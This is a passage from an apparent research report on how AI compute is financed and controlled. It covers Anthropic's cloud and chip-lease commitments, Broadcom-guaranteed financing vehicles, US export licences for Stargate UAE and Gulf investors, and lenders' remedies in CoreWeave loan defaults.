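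The three minimums together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of $39 billion, so these contracts commit it to spending nearly as much each year as it now spends with all its suppliers.

### Suppliers that own shares and compete with Claude

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares, and Amazon agreed in April to buy about $5 billion. Each signed a compute contract with Anthropic in the same month as its share purchase.

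The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent. Wallstreetcn put the stake of Google's parent, Alphabet, at about 14 per cent in June, so Google may have little room to increase its stake. But each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps give Anthropic little protection. Amazon and Google may want them for their own accounting or antitrust reasons.

Anthropic's share structure gives it better protection. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A supplier would therefore have to use compute or financing to influence Anthropic.

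Both investors have promised more money if certain conditions are met. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google until December 2030 if it meets certain terms in its compute agreements with third parties and reaches revenue targets over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them, so the funding could be unavailable when Anthropic is struggling to use the minimum compute it has committed to buy. The amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the November stock market listing.

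Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which depends on a compute-capacity milestone. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that this facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, so it would end in May 2029.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that it could not convert into shares without exceeding its cap. When the loans mature, Amazon can keep money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements instead of waiting for repayment in cash. If Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion, for example, it could keep that money and reduce the loans by the same amount. Amazon would then be repaid first, out of income that Anthropic might need to pay other suppliers.

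This financing is circular, like Nvidia's with CoreWeave, but only in part. Google's recent share purchase and its full financing line total $30 billion, a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Google. Amazon's equivalent $20 billion is 18 per cent of the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Most of the payments will therefore have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

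Anthropic warns in the S-1 that the cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. The first risk is greater for late deliveries, renewals and capacity Anthropic has not yet ordered than for capacity it has already reserved, since a supplier that withheld reserved capacity would breach the contract and could lose the minimum payments. The second risk is harder to avoid, because a company that supplies this much compute will almost inevitably learn how fast Claude is growing.

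### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on these competitors through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment for five years. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute investment.

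The attraction is partly price. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that a building with power but no chips costs about $2 million per megawatt a year to rent, while neoclouds have recently charged about $16 million for a complete service with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Anthropic's first big chip lease finances about $35 million of equipment per megawatt, which would cost roughly $8.3 million a year to repay over five years at 6 per cent. Adding the building brings this to about $10.3 million, before electricity and staff. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but it suggests that Anthropic could save a good deal by doing without a cloud company.

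Broadcom, which works with Google on the design of TPUs, is helping Anthropic pay for leased equipment by extending it credit. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) for the quarterly fees an Anthropic subsidiary owes it under the lease. Anthropic receives no cash from this credit and cannot use it for anything else.

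The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of fees for five years, it would owe $1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The line gives Anthropic time while a new site starts earning money, but deferring fees this way is expensive.

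### Who stands behind the chip debt

Other investors are paying for chips through special-purpose vehicles. On 9 June 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced a financing programme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, starting with $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity. Apollo's Atlas SP Partners set up a vehicle that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. These are probably the chips that Epoch AI had expected Anthropic to buy outright.

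The debt terms below come from Quartz (2026), and the equity figure from Wallstreetcn.

| Source of money | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Atlas SP's equity | $0.8 billion | None | No |

Broadcom supports the senior chip debt, though sources disagree about who guarantees it. Broadcom disclosed in a filing that it backs as much as $29 billion of the deal, and *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* (Campbell and Pau) also identifies it as the key backer. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that names Google instead. Wallstreetcn reports that Google guarantees the leases on the five sites where the chips will go, which could explain the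 confusion.

As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release but called it only "a customer" in the filing that disclosed the guarantee. Some readers may therefore also have missed Broadcom's role.

Broadcom pays only if Anthropic stops paying rent and the chips then sell for less than the senior debt:

Broadcom's payment = min($29 billion, max(0, senior debt − sale proceeds))

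If Anthropic defaulted when the vehicle still owed $20 billion on its A notes, and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the $8 billion shortfall and holders of the B notes would get nothing from the sale. The vehicle repays the A notes over five years, so Broadcom's exposure shrinks as the chips age. Google would be an obvious buyer for the chips, since it already runs TPUs and could take over the leases on the buildings.

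A second vehicle followed in October, with $63 billion of financing from Blackstone and three banks. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report, says Broadcom is again supporting the senior debt, this time about $43.5 billion. Deliveries should begin in 2027. The two vehicles may well account for most of Anthropic's $125.2 billion of equipment lease payments.

If all the money were drawn and the chips became worthless, Broadcom could owe up to about $72.5 billion across both deals. That is more than the $65 billion of debt it had in May, when it held $19.6 billion in cash. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but has warned that several such deals in quick succession would raise its risk. Broadcom wants to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's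 access to cheap chip leases so depends on how much more risk Broadcom's lenders will accept.

### Theseus Infrastructure

Anthropic has also found investors to build data centres for its use alone. In August 2026 it announced Theseus Infrastructure with Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian investment manager, and GIC, which invests Singapore's state reserves. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus and supply most of the equity for each project. Theseus will develop and operate the sites, and Anthropic will be the anchor tenant on long leases.

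The partners have not said how much they will spend, how much capacity they will build or where. They have not published lease terms either, so the table compares what Anthropic would normally control, assuming it leases its chips separately, as it does elsewhere under Anthropic Direct.

| | Cloud contract | Theseus site |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the site | The cloud company decides | Theseus adapts it to Anthropic's needs |
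| Choice of chips | Anthropic chooses from what the cloud company offers | Anthropic, within what the building and its lenders allow |
| Running the building | The cloud company | Theseus |
| Running the machines | The cloud company | Anthropic or a contractor it chooses |
| Other users | The cloud company's own teams and other customers share its data centres | None |
| Fastest way to cut Anthropic off | The cloud company suspends its account | Theseus cuts power or access, or goes through the lease's default process |
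| If chips fail or arrive late | Mostly the cloud company's problem | Mostly Anthropic's problem |

The biggest benefit of Theseus for Anthropic is that its landlords, Macquarie and GIC, don't develop AI models. They want rent and have no use for the building's TPUs. Anthropic's engineers can also adapt the site to its models, as Google's engineers can in their company's data centres.

In exchange, Anthropic has to coordinate the layers that a cloud company would normally combine for it. It needs both the chips and a finished building before it can use either. A person familiar with Anthropic's earlier chip and compute contracts told The Information that their start dates depend on when the data centres are ready, which protects Anthropic from paying for chips it can't use yet. It would need similar protection in the Theseus leases in case the chips were late.

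Anthropic would still be a tenant, and Macquarie's funds and GIC would keep the building when the lease ended. Theseus could also refuse changes that made the building less attractive to a later tenant. Long leases would add fixed payments to the minimums Anthropic already owes the cloud companies.

### Whether many suppliers reduce dependence

Anthropic can run its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. It has spent years on software that sends each job to suitable hardware at one of its suppliers, and it argues in the S-1 that this lowers costs and makes it less dependent on any one of them. This flexibility, which few developers have, is a good defence against trouble at a single company. If Microsoft delivers late or Amazon demands too high a price for a renewal, Anthropic can put more work elsewhere, provided it has capacity there.

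Its fleet may become less varied, though. 22V Research expects Broadcom chips to make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027. Many of the Broadcom chips could depend on Broadcom for supply and much of their financing, even if they sit in different companies' buildings. This is one firm's estimate, but the $98 billion raised for the two chip vehicles makes it plausible.

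Having many suppliers does not protect Anthropic if its own sales disappoint, because it owes each of them separately. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. That is 15 per cent of what it owes for the year from October. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that commit to several years of minimum spending, which passes some of the risk on to them.

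Ordering too little compute is expensive too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a shortage could send customers to competitors, and that the company has to order capacity years before it knows what demand will be. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 support his point. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss in one quarter, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute. It would have broken even if that compute had cost about 11 per cent less.

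Amodei also said that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Anthropic looks able to make its payments for the next year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in its listing on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums are about three times what it owes in the year from October.

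Anthropic would run out of cash around the end of 2029 if revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter rate of about $31 billion a year. It would use up about $34 billion of its cash in the first year and $80 billion a year after that. This calculation spreads the later payments evenly and ignores new financing, cost cuts and contracts that Anthropic could cancel. Flat revenue would also be a dramatic change for a company whose sales grew by 47 per cent in a single quarter. But the calculation shows that Anthropic needs revenue growth to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

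## Gulf campuses: state-backed owners, American operators and export licences

OpenAI and its suppliers need the US government's permission to send chips to their planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster and names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The cluster is to be the first part of the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries had announced shortly before, during President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates.

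G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the campus's owner is very close to the state but is not a government department.

### Who holds what at Stargate UAE

G42 is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The developer is Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company. It is unclear who owns the land, which lies near Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi.

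It is also unclear who owns the chips. Oracle is the most likely owner of the first ones. It supplies the chips at Abilene, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the US government cleared American companies such as Oracle to export chips to the UAE before it let G42 buy any. G42 wanted to own advanced chips as well, and in November 2025 it got permission to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt example campus holds about 84,000, so that allowance would have filled less than half of Stargate UAE's first phase.

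Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI said an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free throughout the UAE.

In early December 2026 the site was not yet in service. Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test their equipment before customers use it, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A year earlier, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, had promised this capacity for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The delay is short for a project of this size, especially one built partly during a war.

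If filled with GB300s, the first phase would provide about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt around late 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others.

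### How an export licence gives a government control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American chips abroad. Normally the exporter applies for a licence and names the chips, the company that will receive them and the end users. End users are the companies that receive and use the hardware, not the people who use services such as ChatGPT. BIS can refuse the licence, limit the number of chips or attach conditions.

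For the UAE, the licence requirement covers the most powerful AI chips, the servers that contain them, and a second group of somewhat weaker chips. It applies to transfers inside the country as well as to imports, which gives the US government something close to a veto over the sale of equipment it doesn't own. For example, Oracle would need US permission to sell its machines in Abu Dhabi to an Emirati company that BIS had not approved.

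In July 2026 BIS replaced many individual licences with a list of approved recipients. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), treats different groups as follows.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
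| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review licence applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | Can apply for a licence or a place on the list |

Every end user of a shipment and the company that finally receives it must be on the list. A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

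The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so in eight months G42 went from a maximum of 35,000 GB300s to as many as it could buy. But to stay on the list, it has to "become" a US company by 6 April 2027 or apply again. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule doesn't define what this means. G42 might have to move its headquarters, sell most of its shares to Americans, or both.

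G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites. If they sell, the US government, which owns no share of the campus, will have used an expiring export permission to change who owns it.

#### Security conditions

When the Commerce Department approved G42's first chips, it imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements" on the company but did not list them in its announcement. Morgan Lewis gives some idea of them, describing physical security, cybersecurity and measures against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to someone the US government has not approved. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres, The Next Web reported.

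After talks in March 2026, the State Department tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". In its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the department acknowledged that G42 was operating a "Regulated Technology Environment". G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture". The name suggests that both sides would see the same information about the chips, but the details would determine how much the US government could see.

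#### What the US government can take away

BIS can let G42's permission expire, or change the rule to remove any other company. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which would make it hard for that company to buy most American technology. The Biden administration considered this for G42. Shipments to companies on the July list are still subject to other American rules on users and uses, so some could be illegal.

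These measures mainly stop future deliveries. An expired licence doesn't switch off chips that are already running, and BIS has no staff operating them. The effect would grow as the chips aged, because G42 would need American permission to replace them. If somebody diverted chips illegally, American companies that knew about it would also have to stop servicing those chips.

The US government could probably act faster through the operator. Oracle and OpenAI are American companies, and either could cut off a customer's access in minutes if a lawful order required it. The government has no equally fast option for chips that G42 owns and runs itself.

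### Licences in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Chip numbers in the early licences are in units of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, so the licences look larger than they were. The figures for Microsoft come from Microsoft and ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. Those for G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, come from the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

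| Date | Recipient | What the US government allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, supplied as GB300s |
| Autumn 2025 | Oracle and other American companies, in the UAE | Chips for deals worth billions of dollars |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
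| July 2026 | Approved recipients in the UAE | No numerical limit |

An A100 can perform a little under a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Microsoft's two allowances together are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. G42's 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, more than three times as many. Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

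Like G42, Humain has a state-backed owner and uses American technology. Its backer is the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's state fund. The company plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and in September 2026 was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco. xAI is to be the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt data centre, according to the news summary site Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

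Humain said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips. Its November 2025 allowance covers 6 per cent of that number and would fill about a sixth of the xAI site. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status in July 2026, so Humain still has to ask the US government for a larger allowance. This gives the US government more regular control over Humain's growth than over G42's, at least until April 2027.

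### Gulf money in American data centres

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American AI infrastructure in return for access to chips. OpenAI presented Emirati investment in its American Stargate sites as the other half of the Abu Dhabi deal. Much of the UAE's AI investment goes through MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX, which was one of the four original backers of Stargate and has also bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

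MGX made its largest move into data centres through the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group it created in September 2024 with Microsoft, BlackRock and BlackRock's subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners. Nvidia and xAI joined later, and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, also put in money. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers, an American landlord, at a value of about $40 billion including debt. Aligned had 50 campuses in the Americas with more than 5 gigawatts running or planned, as much power as the whole Abu Dhabi campus is meant to have.

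The buyers did not announce how they would divide the shares or the votes. An investor in a fund normally receives regular accounts but has no say in running a particular data centre. A direct co-owner with a large stake often gets a board seat, budgets and leasing reports, and a veto over major borrowing or a sale. MGX was a named buyer as well as a member of the partnership, so it probably has some of these stronger rights. Kuwait and Temasek, which invested through the partnership, probably have fewer. None of these rights would let an investor use the tenants' chips or see the models on them. (Singapore's other big state investor, GIC, part-owns Theseus, Anthropic's planned landlord.)

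#### What American investment review covers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gets a board seat, access to important non-public technical information, or a say in certain major decisions. CFIUS can demand conditions, such as limits on what the investor may see, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

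Data centre landlords don't fit neatly into these categories. The committee's list of critical infrastructure includes data centres at the landing points of undersea cables, but not data centres in general. Landlords also don't usually develop critical technology, since their tenants bring the chips. A small foreign stake in an ordinary campus may therefore fall outside the review unless the landlord holds sensitive data. A stake that gives a foreign state control would still be covered.

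The July export rule could slightly reduce what Emirati investors have to report to CFIUS. An investor generally has to notify CFIUS before making certain investments in a company that develops critical technology if exporting that technology to the investor would require US permission. Morgan Lewis thinks the rule may free the UAE government from some of these filings. The rule doesn't free G42 from them, and MGX isn't on the list of approved recipients.

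### American influence and Emirati aims

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, called the new policy a move from "blanket restriction to managed diffusion" in The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025). Supporters argue that Gulf states have the money and power to build large AI campuses anyway, so the US is better off supplying them on its own terms than leaving the market to China. They can point to two concessions, the UAE's agreement to cut its AI ties with China and G42's removal of its Huawei equipment before it got any of the newest chips.

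The argument is strongest for Stargate UAE, where American companies will decide who can use the machines. It is weaker for the chips that G42 buys and runs for itself, because there the US depends on monitoring and on G42's wish to keep receiving new chips.

#### Chinese access

Critics doubt that G42 has earned this trust. A 2022 US intelligence assessment found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China then used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report cited in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The assessment predates both the removal of Huawei equipment and the monitoring, so it is better evidence of the company's past conduct than of how it would behave today.

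Another worry is enforcement. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. Officials had argued over G42's earlier licences partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld the new rule would end that debate inside the administration. The rule also removes a chance to examine each large order before it ships, while the head of BIS has said its enforcement arm is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

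Smuggling thousands of chips out of a guarded campus would be hard to hide. A Chinese company could more easily rent time on them through a front company in another country. The US now requires a licence for large-scale remote access of this kind, but an operator can comply only if it knows who its customer really is.

#### Military use and the UAE's own aims

The July rule allows the Emirati armed forces to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS cites the two countries' defence partnership and the UAE's role in the war with Iran as justification. These are reasonable grounds for cooperation now, but data centres last for decades, and the UAE might use its computing capacity in a future conflict in ways the US opposes.

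The US could then threaten to withhold new chips, but withholding them would do the US more harm as American companies come to rely on the campus. OpenAI could manage without 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, about a tenth of the capacity it had at the end of 2025, but losing a full gigawatt would be much more damaging. The UAE also controls the territory, the police and the power supply, and in a serious dispute it could stop American staff from reaching the machines.

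#### Payments to the Trump family's company

Some opponents question the motives behind the policy. Four days before Trump's inauguration, UAE-affiliated officials and entities invested $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. Sheikh Tahnoun backed the investment, which bought almost half of the company. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported.

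Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. The payments are a good reason to ask whether officials considered only the national interest, but they are not evidence that any chips have reached China.

### Data centres as targets

The war that began in February 2026 showed that Gulf data centres are vulnerable to military attack, which export licence conditions cannot prevent. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

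In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The nearby air base, which hosts American troops, came under attack during the war. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that construction continued and that state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting.

Emirati officials have been revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters. Most of it will probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus of about 26 square kilometres. The officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors for drones and missiles, and extra power and cooling equipment. They may put facilities for military data inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

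An attack could cost the owner of the chips more than the owner of the buildings. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus. If Oracle owns the chips in the first phase, it could therefore lose about twice as much as G42 in a direct hit, before any insurance. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so both companies would need special cover or a government's promise to pay.

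Spreading the remaining 4 gigawatts across several sites would limit the damage from one attack but make the capacity less useful for the largest training runs. Inference should be affected much less. The first phase will stay near the air base, with some added protection against air attacks.

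## How the arrangements compare on control, loss and default

In this table, Abilene represents Stargate, and the five sites with leased TPUs represent Anthropic.

| Case | Owns the building | Owns the chips | Operates | Decides whose work runs | Can end it, and how soon | Loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fleet | Google, plus landlords | Google | Google | Google, except on reserved capacity | Google, at once for unreserved chips; Anthropic's contract runs to 2033 | Google, less customers' minimum payments |
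| CoreWeave | Mostly landlords | CoreWeave's vehicles | CoreWeave | Customers with reserved capacity | Customers, by not renewing, mostly within four years | Customers until contracts end, then CoreWeave and its lenders |
| Hyperion | Blue Owl's side 80%, Meta 20% | Meta, presumably | Meta | Meta | Meta, from 2033 and every four years after | Mostly Meta, through rent and its guarantee |
| Stargate, Abilene | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Oracle, perhaps leasing some | Oracle | OpenAI | Terms not public | OpenAI, then Oracle if OpenAI can't pay |
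| Colossus | SpaceX | SpaceX and Valor | SpaceX | SpaceX and its tenants | Anthropic or SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX |
| Anthropic's leased TPUs | TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 and others | A vehicle set up by Atlas SP | Probably Fluidstack | Anthropic | Chip leases last five years, the known building leases ten | Anthropic, then Google on rent and Broadcom on chips |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably Oracle at first | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | Contract terms not public; G42's US chip permission expires in April 2027 | G42 on buildings, probably Oracle on chips |

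Google and SpaceX have the most power as owners because they also run the machines. Both can use their uncommitted capacity as they like, and SpaceX can also recover most of its committed capacity within months. G42 will have similar power over chips it buys and runs itself, for as long as the US government lets it replace them.

A majority stake can bring little control. Blue Owl's funds hold 80 per cent of Hyperion but have no say in what runs there. Valor bought chips at Colossus, but SpaceX's auditor concluded that SpaceX's subsidiary still controlled the chips. Nvidia has less than 2 per cent of CoreWeave's votes but probably influences CoreWeave more than Blue Owl influences Hyperion, because CoreWeave can't grow without Nvidia's chips.

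A company's option to leave a site can matter more than the size of its stake. According to IFR, Hyperion is important enough that S&P would normally treat the site's obligations as Meta's own, but S&P decided not to because the leases give Meta enough freedom to leave.

### What each kind of owner wants

A hyperscaler builds data centres to serve its own products and its cloud customers. A neocloud has to satisfy its lenders and a few large tenants. An infrastructure fund wants many years of contracted rent. A state fund wants a return but also has national aims, such as attracting an AI industry.

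Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre, full of working chips, becomes available during a shortage. A start-up without a credit rating offers the highest price, but only for a year. A large company with an excellent rating offers 15 per cent less for ten years.

A hyperscaler might turn both down. Microsoft put its own products and research teams ahead of its cloud customers in early 2026, although this cost it sales.

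A neocloud would usually prefer the large company, because it can borrow against that contract. But when CoreWeave announced its DDTL 5.5 loan, it said lenders would now finance shorter contracts, which lets it serve more kinds of customers. When those contracts end, CoreWeave can rent out the capacity again, though only to customers that meet criteria in the loan agreement.

An infrastructure fund would almost certainly choose the large company. Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion financing, explains in its briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that depend on the tenant. A one-year lease would therefore support very little debt, however high the rent.

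A state-backed owner such as G42 might accept less money to keep the building for government agencies or a local company. The location also matters. MGX, which owns a stake in the American landlord Aligned, will probably behave like any other infrastructure investor, because the UAE gains little from choosing the tenants of a building in Texas.

### From a missed payment to a takeover

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0 sets out what lenders can do if the borrower defaults on this chip-backed loan. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle that can draw up to $3.1 billion, and its income comes from two customers without investment-grade ratings. It pays 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, twice the margin on the loan that Meta's contract supports.

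If one of the two customers runs out of money, the vehicle can probably keep paying its lenders for a while from its cash reserve. When a monthly repayment falls short, CoreWeave has 30 days to put in new equity. During that time the lenders can refuse to lend more, but the shortfall doesn't entitle them to demand early repayment or seize anything. After a certain date, CoreWeave can do this in no more than three months out of any four.

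The loan can also go into default before anyone misses a payment. This happens if a customer cancels its whole contract, or if a landlord ends the lease on a data centre that houses the chips, once any period for putting things right has passed. If a contract is only suspended, the vehicle has 90 days to replace it with a comparable one.

#### The call on the guarantor

CoreWeave guarantees DDTL 5.0, so the lenders can ask it to pay what the vehicle can't. The guarantee is unsecured and is worth least when CoreWeave is also in financial trouble. S&P Global Ratings expected holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes to recover about 25 per cent in a default (*CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer Credit Rating*, 2025).

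Google is a much stronger guarantor, but its guarantee has conditions. At TeraWulf's site in New York, the guarantee begins only once construction is complete and Fluidstack's lease has started, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026). If the building is more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can end the lease and Google owes nothing. Quinn Emanuel is a litigation firm with an interest in predicting lawsuits, but the bond documents also warned investors that TeraWulf and Google might disagree about whether Google had to pay.

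Investors seem to consider a hyperscaler's guarantee slightly weaker than a direct lease to the hyperscaler. Clifford Chance compares two projects by the same developer. At River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guarantees the rent of an unrated tenant, while at Beacon Point in Texas a hyperscaler rents the space itself. The Texas bonds paid about 0.2 percentage points less. The bond sales were six weeks apart and the construction terms differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

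Rating agencies also disagree on how to count guarantees. IFR reports that S&P attaches no value to Meta's residual value guarantee at Hyperion. According to Quinn Emanuel, however, Moody's plans to adjust its ratings of technology companies for such contingent promises.

#### The lenders step in

If nobody cures the default, the lenders can have their agent, Morgan Stanley, demand immediate repayment of the whole DDTL 5.0 loan. If the vehicle files for bankruptcy, the loan comes due automatically. Early repayment carries a penalty during the first three years, and the penalty still applies after a default. If the vehicle owed $2 billion in the second year, the penalty would add $40 million.

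The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the vehicle owns, including its customer contracts and data centre leases, and on the shares in the vehicle itself. Even if they took the shares and left the chips in place, they would still need a company to run them, which could be CoreWeave, if it was still functioning, or another neocloud.

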